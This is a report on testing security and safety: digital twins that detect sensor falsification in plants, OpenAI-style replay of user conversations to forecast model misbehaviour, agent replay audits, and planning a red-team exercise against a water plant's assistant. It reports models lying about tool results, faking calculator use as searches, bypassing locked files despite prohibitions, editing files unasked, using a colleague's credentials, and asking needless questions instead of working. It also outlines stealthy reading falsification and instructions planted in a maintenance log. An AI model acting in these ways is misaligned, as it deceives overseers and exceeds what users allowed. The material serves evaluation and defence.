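Testers can use a twin to replay recorded events. They load the state of the plant from just before an incident, feed in the recorded commands, and check whether the twin's levels and flows follow the recorded ones. If they do, the testers can run the incident again with one thing changed, such as an earlier alarm, which they couldn't do with a recording alone.

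Testers can also simulate an attack that has never occurred. To test the plant's assistant, they could fake a low chlorine reading in the twin, apply the assistant's recommendation there, and have the twin calculate the resulting dose. These simulations don't have to run in real time, so testers can try thousands of variations overnight if the model is fast enough.

The same method can check a defence. Cutting off a hijacked controller may stop an intruder, but it may also stop a pump that the plant needs. *BALLAST* (2026) argues that a twin should certify an automated countermeasure as safe before it is used on the physical plant. It also observes that twins in security research usually have only a passive or diagnostic role.

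A twin can also run beside the plant and flag differences between the two. Alcaraz and colleagues show how in experiments on a small rig of sensors, lamps and motors that imitates a room's controls. In normal operation, pressing a real button unlocked both the real door and its copy in the twin, with a short delay. When the researchers disconnected the twin from the rig, pressing the twin's button unlocked only the twin's door, as it should in a what-if test.

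They then attacked a lamp whose brightness depended on a dial, using a forged command to change the brightness without touching the dial. The twin calculated the brightness from the dial's position, so its simulated lamp did not change, and the difference between the two lamps exposed the attack. With automatic correction switched off, the real lamp kept the false setting until somebody intervened. With correction switched on, the twin restored the right brightness shortly after each of two attacks.

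This worked because the twin had a genuine reading of the dial. If the attacker had falsified that reading instead, the real lamp and its copy would have shown the same wrong brightness. A twin that runs beside a plant is good at detecting equipment behavior that the equipment's inputs don't explain, but it depends on receiving accurate readings of those inputs.

### How model error hides an attack

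The size of the twin's own errors also limits what it can detect. Suppose the twin of the tank resets to the measured level once a minute, and nobody has noticed the worn pump. Over each minute, the gap between twin and plant grows from zero to 30 millimetres. If the alarm threshold is 20 millimetres, there is a false alarm 40 seconds into every minute. Raising the threshold to 40 millimetres stops the false alarms, but a falsified reading can then differ from the twin's prediction by up to 40 millimetres without setting off the alarm.

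The attacker may be able to falsify the level by even more than that. At the end of each minute, the real level is 30 millimetres below the twin's because the pump is worn. An attacker could report a level 40 millimetres above the twin's, which is 70 millimetres above the real one.

In a tank several metres deep, even 70 millimetres may be harmless. A slow falsification is more dangerous. Suppose the pump is in good condition, so the level is rising by 1 millimetre a second, but an attacker makes the reported level rise by only 0.5. The gap between the predicted and reported levels reaches 30 millimetres, which is below the threshold, before the twin restarts its prediction from the false reading. After half an hour, the water has risen by 1.8 metres and the reported level by 0.9, without an alarm. A controller that relies on the reported level may keep pumping until the tank overflows.

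The level readings in this attack are the same as those a worn pump would produce. Automatic recalibration would lower the twin's figure for the pump to 0.009 and remove even the 30-millimetre gap. A flow meter on the inlet would still show 0.010 and expose the attack, unless the attacker could falsify that reading as well.

A more accurate twin would help by allowing a lower threshold, but even with a threshold of 10 millimetres, an attacker could falsify the level by almost 300 millimetres in half an hour. In *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026) confirm that false readings within normal physical bounds remain hard to detect, and say that deep-learning detectors often miss them.

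One remedy is to consider how long a gap lasts and how it develops, as well as its size. *Digital Twin Degradation* (2026) does this with a program that learned from normal operation to predict the next readings. The researchers tested it on recordings from SWaT, HAI and BATADAL, and deliberately put the predictions out of step with the data or hid some readings. The best detection rate on SWaT was 98 per cent, and false-alarm rates were below 2 per cent.

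This is a twin only in the loose sense, because the program worked from recordings and had no link to a running plant. If the false-alarm figure applies to each one-second reading, a rate of 2 per cent would mean about 1,700 false flags a day. In the tank example, the method should detect that the gap always has the same sign, but an engineer would still have to find out whether the cause was an attacker or the pump.

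### Attackers that practise on virtual networks

In *Digital Twin for Adaptive Adversary Emulation in IIoT Control Networks*, Parada, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) trained automated attackers on virtual industrial networks. They call their system a twin in the strict sense, and their design does include a physical plant that exchanges updates with the software in both directions. But accurate twins are expensive to produce, so they wrote an algorithm to generate networks with the typical structure of industrial ones. The networks in the experiments therefore represent a type of plant, not a particular one, which makes them digital models in Kritzinger and Karner's scheme.

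They began with individual virtual devices. An automated attacker scanned each one for weaknesses, looked these up in public databases and tried published attack programs. The team repeated this many times to calculate a success rate for each kind of device. They then drew simplified maps of whole networks, on which attacks succeeded or failed at random, according to the rate for the device being attacked. The attackers could practise on these maps very quickly because no software had to run on the devices.

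Attackers and defenders practised in matches, starting at random points inside the network and trying to take over devices. An attacker won when the total importance of the devices it held reached a threshold. A device's importance depended on its role in controlling other devices and on how many of the network's shortest routes passed through it. Up to 10 per cent of the devices were decoys that added nothing to the total.

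The attackers learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that led to rewards. After each match, it updated the value of its moves with this rule:

Q(s, b) ← Q(s, b) + α × [R + γ × max Q(s′, b′) − Q(s, b)]

Here Q(s, b) is the learned value of making move b in situation s, and R is the reward, which is positive after a win and negative after a defeat. The term max Q(s′, b′) is the value of the best move in the next situation. The setting α controls how quickly the values change, and γ controls how much future rewards count. Recording who held each of 100 devices would have produced 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, far too many to learn, so the team described each situation only by the attacker's starting point and the number of attackers on its side.

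The defenders didn't learn. They followed fixed rules and spread to any free device within reach, in imitation of an automatic recovery system.

The researchers generated ten networks at each of four sizes (10, 20, 50 and 100 devices) and ran 100,000 matches on each network. On networks with 10 or 20 devices, each side won about half the time, and the starting positions often decided the result. On networks with 50 or 100 devices, the attackers won clearly more often. One 50-device network produced many matches without a winner, because much of it was shaped like a star and neither side could safely move through the centre.

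Finally, the team ran the trained attackers on one of the 100-device networks with every device running as software, so the attackers had to break in with real attack programs. The attackers won 73 of 100 matches and the defenders won 27. If the matches were independent, this is compatible with a true win rate for the attackers of about 63 to 81 per cent.

The result is good evidence that an attacker can practise on a simplified map and then succeed on a much more detailed virtual network, at least when both have the same layout. It does not show how often attacks on a real plant would succeed, because the attackers started inside the network, the team deliberately chose devices with known weaknesses, and the defender followed fixed rules. The attackers won by controlling important devices, but the test did not simulate any water or machinery, so it did not show what an attacker could do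 with those devices.

The attackers' habits may be more useful in practice than their win rate. The attackers tended to avoid the most central control devices and take over the devices around them. A plant's security team could use a similar map of its own network to decide where to put its defences.

### A twin of an emulated hospital

*An Emulation-Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (Rawat, Bairagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin of a hospital's computer systems, built from software containers. The systems include patient records, an imaging archive, simulated insulin pumps, and a software PLC that controls heating and ventilation. Firewalls divide the containers into an internet zone, a buffer zone, an office network and a control network. The twin collects their logs and traffic, displays each system's condition, and can send commands back,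 for instance to block an address or restart a device.

Data therefore flows both ways, but the twin's counterpart is also software, and no real hospital is involved. The researchers say so, and they call the system "emulation-anchored" for this reason.

The twin gives each system an anomaly score between 0 and 1, based on its logs and traffic. It marks a system as suspicious at 0.55 and as compromised at 0.75. A compromised system also raises the scores of the systems it can contact. To check for false alarms, the researchers recorded 300 seconds of normal operation and took 56 snapshots. The highest score was 0.35, on the public web server, so the twin raised no false alarm.

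That is a weak test, because each snapshot used 30 seconds of traffic and 300 seconds contain only ten such periods that don't overlap. Ten independent trials without a false alarm would put an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the false-alarm rate. The researchers had also chosen the thresholds and other settings to keep ordinary web traffic below the alarm level.

In the staged attack, an intruder from the internet guessed the password of a computer in the buffer zone and took it over around step 145. From there the intruder took over an administrator's computer on the office network around step 178 and began sending random values to the PLC, which didn't require a password. The firewalls recorded a rise in traffic at each stage.

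The researchers also trained a defender with reinforcement learning. It received traffic counts from the firewalls and could block or allow an address or port, or do nothing. Its reward was +1 if the two targeted computers had recorded no failed logins in the past five seconds, and −1 if they were under attack. Over repeated rounds it learned to stop the password guessing.

The reward has a serious gap because it doesn't penalise the defender for blocking legitimate users. A defender could earn the maximum reward by shutting off remote access for everyone, including an engineer trying to fix the ventilation. An intruder who logged in with a stolen password would also cause no failed logins. Rawat's team recognise the general danger that a defence could interrupt medical services, and they plan to have people approve the defender's actions. A better reward would also count the legitimate connections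 that the defender cuts off.

The twin's speed is also easy to misread, because it was measured on a software PLC running on the researchers' computer. Writing values to this PLC and reading them back took a median of 0.901 milliseconds over 20 trials, and the slowest took 47 milliseconds. This is fast enough for training and experiments, but Rawat and colleagues state that the system doesn't reproduce the timing of real PLCs, their firmware, sensor noise, or the physics of heating and electricity. Researchers can therefore use it to trace an intruder's route to the ventilation controller, but not to find out how soon an operating theatre would become too hot.

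### Whether a twin is worth building

One advantage of digital twins is safety. Parada's attackers could break into devices a hundred at a time without stopping a factory, and Rawat's intruder could send random commands to a ventilation system with no patients in the building. Twins also allow far more repetition than physical testbeds, none of which could host a million matches.

But an ordinary simulation or virtual testbed also offers both of these. A twin should add knowledge of one particular plant, and there is little evidence that it does. Parada's networks were generated by an algorithm and Rawat's hospital doesn't exist, so neither Parada nor Rawat could compare results with a real site. Alcaraz's twin did have a physical counterpart, but it was a tabletop rig. Experts repeatedly told the National Academies that the publicity around digital twins outweighs the evidence of success.

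A more basic objection is that a twin leaves things out. The tank equation doesn't include the rim, so if the pump keeps running, the calculated level will rise past the top of the tank. Engineers can easily add a rim, but they are less likely to think of the air that a pump sucks in when a tank is nearly empty, or the electrical cabinet that stands where the overflow would go. Empl and colleagues list high fidelity among the benefits of twins and achieving it among the unsolved challenges. The National Academies advise making a twin only as detailed as its purpose requires. This is sensible for maintenance, where engineers know which wear they are looking for, but harder to follow in security, where the details that matter depend on what the attacker chooses to do.

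Calibration makes this problem worse. Engineers tune a twin on records of normal operation, because a working plant has few records of anything else, and then use it to predict what happens in an attack. A twin that has matched the tank's level to within 5 millimetres for a year may have had no data on levels near the top or bottom, which an attacker would try to reach.

Neither Parada's nor Rawat's experiment included the people who run a plant. A real operator might notice that a pump sounds wrong, or might trust a false reading and make things worse. The water plant's assistant can act only through its operators, so a test without them would not show how it affects the plant. The best remedy is to have real operators work at a copy of their usual screens, with the twin supplying the readings, though they may behave differently when they know their mistakes can't harm anyone.

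The cost of a digital twin depends on what the owner wants. Running the software can take little computing power. Rawat's twin of a whole hospital used less than 1.4 per cent of the processing capacity of one computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Building and maintaining an accurate twin is harder. Empl's survey notes that each twin is custom-made because every industrial site is different, and that few specialists understand both industrial control and security. A small town's water utility may do better to model only the two or three tanks where an overflow or a shortage would do the most harm.

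The worst outcome would be a twin that makes its owner overconfident. If an attack succeeds in the twin, engineers can check, for example, whether the real pump would accept the same command. But an attack may fail in the twin only because the model is missing something. The owner can reduce this risk by testing the twin on unusual but harmless events. Whenever staff shut down a pump for maintenance or drain a tank for cleaning, the engineers can have the twin predict the levels in advance, then compare the predictions with the sensor readings.

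## Replaying real usage to predict a language model's behaviour after release

How a language model behaves after release depends largely on what people ask it, so a test meant to approximate deployment needs realistic user messages. These are hard to invent, but a company that already runs a chat service has records of what millions of real users typed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such records in a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes past conversations with an old model, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how often the new model misbehaves.

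The method resembles a digital twin because it uses recent data from one service to model that service, though Williams and colleagues don't make this comparison. The resemblance is limited because a deployment simulation stops after one reply and doesn't calculate how the user reacts, whereas a digital twin of a water tank calculates how the tank will react to a command.

### The five steps

1. Sample. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which gives them a "prefix", and delete the rest.
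2. Regenerate. The new model writes the next reply, in software that imitates the real service as closely as possible.
3. Audit. An automated search goes through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Freeze and estimate. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix a grader for each one. A grader is a language model with written instructions for recognising one kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
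5. Check. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They look for misbehaviour missing from the list, then check whether each listed kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the forecast rates were.

The random sampling in the first step is the main difference from OpenAI's usual safety tests. One of those tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It shows whether a new model handles known hard cases, but a model that fails 10 per cent of them may fail one ordinary conversation in a thousand or one in a million. The share of bad replies in a random sample is an estimate of how often they occur in ordinary conversations.

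Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all lies, the forecast and the rate measured after release will both be half of what they should be, and the forecast will look accurate.

### The design of the study

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they reply. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and software removed identifying details. The researchers left out business accounts, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover, for example, how a model handles a contract that a law firm uploads.

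The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and the other nine concern the model's own conduct, such as lying about what a software tool returned.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. This timing helps prevent the team from adjusting the new forecasts to fit the results, but those forecasts don't show what OpenAI would have known on release day.

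### Forecasts of direction and of rates

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. In the harmful-content categories that Challenging Prompts also covers, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92 per cent), while Challenging Prompts did so for seven (54 per cent). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of changes that large.

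The simulation was right in five cases where the prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where no model failed on the prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. Counting these predictions of no change as errors is reasonable because a test that always returns zero can't detect an increase. Without those three cases, the simulation would be right in nine out of ten and the prompts in seven. If smaller changes count too, the simulation is right in 20 out of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

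Forecasting the actual rates is harder. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7.

A high correlation is limited evidence of a good forecast, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the real rates. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation with the real rates is about 0.88, only slightly higher than the roughly 0.87 obtained by reusing GPT-5.2's real rates unchanged.

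The simulation did not beat this no-change guess in the registered test either. The test scored each forecast p against N real replies, of which the grader flagged K:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better, and errors about common behaviours raise the score most. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66, so there is no evidence of an advantage). The table shows flagged replies per 100,000 for six of the categories.

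| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The registered figure for one category, fabricated facts under GPT-5.2, was miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7. With this error, the simulation did slightly better on average than the no-change guess (p = 0.20), but after the correction it did slightly worse. Williams and colleagues found the error after seeing the outcomes, and reported it even though the correction counted against their method.

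They point out that the simulation was closer than the no-change guess in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories in which the no-change guess was wrong by at least that factor, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be. A better argument for the simulation is that the no-change guess can never warn of a change. For example, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly.

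The simulation predicted rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before release were not significantly more accurate than the Challenging Prompts estimates (p = 0.13).

### Where the errors came from

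The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The predicted direction of change was also wrong, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear when it was about to triple.

There are two possible reasons for such an error. The replay software may differ from the real service, or people may have used GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2. To separate them, the researchers ran an additional simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate in the additional simulation, and r(5.4) for the real rate. Then:

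r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the total error. The first factor on the right comes from changed usage, because the model and software stay the same and only the conversations differ. The second comes from the replay environment, because the model and the source of the conversations stay the same. The two factors can cancel, so a forecast can be right by luck if, for example, changed usage doubles an estimate and the environment halves it.

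The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with different software from the live service's, and they have since fixed this. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict users. But the finding comes from one step between two similar chat models, and usage errors could be much larger if a product changed what people use it for.

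Usage also changes while the model stays the same. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of this variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions, but it suggests that the most recent conversations make the best prefixes for replay.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to reduce the remaining bias. OpenAI simulated both the old and new models and compared the results, rather than comparing a simulation of the new model with the old model's real record. If the replay software halves both rates, their ratio is still correct. Applied to the GPT-5.4 study, this method improves the forecast for harassment but worsens it for sexual content. Simulated harassment was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and scaling GPT-5.2's real rate by that ratio gives about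 54. That is closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, the correction lowers the forecast from 92 to about 81, further from the real rate of 110.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, the simulation predicted about as much harmful content overall as for GPT-5.5. The two changes that stood out were a 40 per cent rise in prohibited sexual content and a fall of roughly 40 per cent in bad responses about mental health. OpenAI identified these with a lenient test that would also flag about one in ten unchanged categories by chance.

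The replay software seems to have improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But step five, the check the method depends on, failed for that release. OpenAI never properly checked its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the software so much that the new measurements were not comparable.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

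A coding agent reads files, runs programs and contacts other computers, sometimes hundreds of times in one session. In a replay, the new model will issue commands that the old one never did, and the replay has to return results for them. Connecting the new model to live systems could cause the damage that the developers want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had another LLM supply the answers. They worked with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex, its coding agent, with GPT-5.4. The new model was GPT-5.5. The simulating LLM had four aids:

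- the original session, so that it could repeat the recorded answer to an identical command, including accidental failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where it could actually run many of the commands
- a searchable database of commands and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the beginning of a session and two possible endings in random order, one real and one simulated. The judge had to pick the real one. Random guessing would pick the simulated ending 50 per cent of the time. The judge picked it 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 per cent when it had all four.

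A more capable judge might still tell the endings apart, especially since the researchers spent eight rounds tuning the simulator against this judge, which they strengthened along the way. The simulator's answers can also be plausible but wrong. If it reports that a program passed tests it would really have failed, nothing looks odd, but the agent has no failure to hide. The more important result is therefore that simulating GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones, a match OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars".

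OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories, for instance by starting work when the user had only asked a question. Almost all of this was minor. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, level 3 misbehaviour occurred in 0.01 per cent of cases for both models and level 4 never occurred.

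The water plant's assistant would be easier to replay than a coding agent, because it only reads data. Testers could hide every historian reading recorded after an operator's question and let an updated model search the rest freely. They would also need the versions of the maintenance log and manuals from that time. If the plant doesn't let operational data leave the site, as is the case at the two power plants Fu and Gabriel describe, the vendor would have to run the replay there.

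### Using public conversations

People outside a company rarely have access to its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried prefixes from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

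Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. That is surprisingly good for data two to three years old. The WildChat predictions were right 63.9 per cent of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category. This is better than guessing, but not accurate enough to choose a model based on one category.

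Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prefixes as in real use, even though the conversations predate the model. A replay can therefore reveal a new behaviour even when the original conversations contain no sign of it.

The method was least accurate in the six categories most relevant to agents, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably account for much of this gap, because the average error across all the conduct categories was only a factor of 3.6. WildChat contains little that resembles agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting.

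Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, which matters when judging whether the model misled someone deliberately. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error in the conduct categories from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for one category, presenting uncertain information as certain.

Public data also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an AI "auditor" invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically (a correlation of 0.97).

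The agreement may mean that everyday chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more modest explanation, that minor but common faults determine much of Petri's overall score. This seems more likely, since ordinary chats offer few chances for serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

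### Replaying agent sessions from outside

Other researchers have begun to build tests from real agent sessions. LURE (live-usage replay evaluations; Ivanov and Africa, 2026) replays a real session and adds a final request that tests the model's alignment. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* that LURE's tests come close to the realism of genuine conversations.

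Some behaviour takes several exchanges to develop, so one added request can't reveal it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) therefore uses an AI auditor to continue the session for up to three exchanges, playing both the user and the tools. Lim and Neo steered each of 100 published coding sessions towards each of three situations, with three models, for 900 tests in all.

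In the first situation, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be locked. The models tried to get round the lock in 87 to 94 per cent of tests. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, two of the models stopped trying, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 still tried in 13 tests out of 100. In the second situation, the user only asked questions, but the models edited files in 6 to 31 per cent of tests. In the third, a colleague's login details were within reach, and the models used them in 1 to 6 per cent of tests. This figure may be too low, because in some tests the agent never came across them.

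A judge compared the continued sessions with a separate set of real ones and picked the continued session as more realistic 42 per cent of the time. The untouched originals scored 43 per cent, and scenarios the auditor had invented from scratch scored 29. The first two scores are close partly because much of each continued session is real. Ahlqvist and colleagues kept only the opening message of 50 real sessions and had an auditor simulate the rest. Even with the better of their two techniques for improving realism, two Claude models preferred the simulated version to the original less than 20 per cent of the time. The two studies used different judges, but the contrast suggests that the continued sessions seemed realistic mainly because they began with a long stretch of real usage.

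LURE and Lim and Neo's method steer the model into a chosen situation, so they don't measure how often it would misbehave in ordinary use. Estimating that requires another number:

rate of misbehaviour = share of sessions with the situation × share of those in which the model misbehaves

If one session in a thousand involved a locked file and the model bypassed 90 per cent of the locks in staged tests, about nine sessions in 10,000 would be affected, assuming the staged locks resemble real ones. A random replay measures this overall rate directly but may contain very few locked files, so the two methods complement each other.

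Replaying a whole session is harder than replaying one reply. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that the user's recorded messages stop making sense once a new agent takes a different path. That study replaces the developer with an LLM given a summary of what the developer wanted. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) also simulates the user, and lists the assumptions involved. The simulated user asks only for things the real user asked for, even if the new agent's work would have prompted other requests. It also reads every step of the work, which a real user may only skim. Such a test could miss cases where a real user would accept bad work because they didn't read it closely.

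The agent's workspace needs rebuilding too. *Trace2Eval* (2026) has an AI agent reconstruct the files and software behind a recorded session, then reruns the original commands in order. Another AI scores how well each result matches the recorded one, from 0 to 1, and the average measures how faithful the reconstruction is. The check is useful before testing a new agent, but it covers only the parts of the workspace that the old agent touched.

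### Rare failures and new uses

Suppose a new model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations. The chance that a replay of 1 million independent conversations includes at least one case is:

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5 per cent

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million will miss it about nine times out of ten. By the 3/n rule, a 95 per cent chance of seeing a case would take about 30 million conversations. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages.

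More data alone won't solve this, because false flags would far outnumber real cases, as false alarms do with the plant's detector. A grader that wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless replies would produce about 100 false flags for each real catastrophe.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose all the catastrophic failures occur in conversations about medicines, which make up 1 per cent of the total, and one in 100,000 of those conversations fails. Replaying 500,000 of them should produce about five failures, and dividing the measured rate by 100 gives the overall rate. But this works only if the developers already suspect that medicines are the problem.

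The audit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. For GPT-5.4, the researchers found no new kind in about 700,000 real conversations, and concluded that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000. This assumes that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this is that the audit detected calculator hacking in retrospect, and calculator hacking was fairly common.

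Replay can also miss problems with new abilities, because people ask a model for what they think it can do. If the water plant's current assistant can't read photographs, its records will contain no questions about photographs of corroded valves. Replaying a year of records at 50 questions a day would give the owner 18,250 tests of an updated model. If the model passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate for similar questions would be about one in 6,000. That bound wouldn't apply to questions about photographs, nor would it apply to an intruder's instructions in the maintenance log unless someone had already tried that attack.

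## How a red-teaming exercise is organised

Red-teamers stage their own attacks rather than wait for somebody to try one. The practice comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game in which blue pieces stood for its own troops and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems. After the September 2001 attacks, the Pentagon set up formal red teams, partly to challenge the assumptions of its own analysts.

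A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), defined AI red-teaming as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system. Almost any test would fit that definition. Red-teaming differs from other testing because it involves an opponent who wants the system to fail and changes tactics when an attempt doesn't work.

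### How it differs from other tests

A penetration test looks for technical weaknesses that would let an intruder into a computer system. At the imaginary water plant, it might find that the server running the operators' assistant has an outdated program with a known flaw. A red team starts from an attacker's goal, such as getting an operator to ignore a real alarm, and tries any route that the rules allow. The route may not involve a technical flaw, and the exercise can also show whether the staff notice the attack.

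Benchmark scores are comparable because every system gets the same questions. Red-teamers choose each attempt based on the last reply, so two teams rarely ask the same things, and their failure counts are hard to compare. Routine quality checks test whether an assistant does its ordinary job, such as finding the right manual page for a pump, but an assistant could pass all of them and still obey an instruction that an intruder has hidden in the maintenance log.

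Red-team findings can become benchmarks. When red-teamers found prompts that made DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, produce prohibited pictures, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many similar prompts and built an automatic test from them. OpenAI can run this test on later versions with little effort, but running it doesn't involve anyone looking for new weaknesses.

Majumdar and colleagues think the usual definition of red-teaming is too narrow. They regard it as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds the system, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all. The water plant's owner, for example, could have asked early on whether the assistant needs to read free-text log entries, when dropping that feature would have taken much less work than removing it from a finished product. But if every critical discussion counts as red-teaming, a vendor can claim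 to have red-teamed a product that nobody has attacked. It is therefore better to ask these questions early but use the term "red-teaming" only for attacks on the system.

### An exercise on the plant's assistant

The owner first needs a question that an exercise can answer. "Is the assistant secure?" is too vague. Ahmad and colleagues suggest specifying the risk, who would suffer from it and who would cause it. For the plant, the question might be whether somebody who writes in the maintenance log can get the assistant to give advice that leads an operator to add too much chlorine to the water.

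The threat model then describes the attacker. This might be a contractor who can add log entries but can't alter sensor readings, knows the plant well, has never attacked an AI system, and has two weeks and an ordinary chatbot subscription. It might instead be an intruder who controls the supervisory software and can fake readings as well. The assistant may withstand the contractor but fail against the intruder. The owner should also check whether the attacker has an easier way to cause the same harm. If the contractor can turn up the dosing pump by hand, fooling the assistant adds little to the danger.

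Next, the owner and the testers agree on rules of engagement. These set out which systems the testers may attack and when, who knows about the exercise, what happens to confidential data, and what legal protection the testers have. The rules also need stop conditions. For this exercise, the testers would stop if any of their messages reached live equipment, if an operator mistook a staged alarm for a real one, if a real emergency began, or if they found signs of a genuine intruder. A named person at the plant should be able to halt the exercise with one phone call.

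The choice of target determines what the result can show. Testers can attack the bare language model, the whole application with its search tools and permissions, or the organisation, which includes the operators and their procedures. A bare model might obey a planted instruction that the application would have filtered out. An application can also cause the model to obey an instruction it would otherwise have ignored, if it pastes log entries into the conversation in a way that makes them look like the operator's own words. Only an exercise that includes operators can show whether anybody would act on bad advice from the model.

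Organisers face a similar choice about when to test. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testing an early version without safeguards helps developers learn what a model can do, but it doesn't measure how safe the finished product is. Testing the released product does measure this, but people are already using it by then.

The team for this exercise needs somebody who knows how to attack language models and somebody who knows the plant's networks. It also needs a process engineer, because a specialist in language models may not realise that a plausible-looking dose is dangerous. An experienced operator can judge which advice colleagues would follow without checking.

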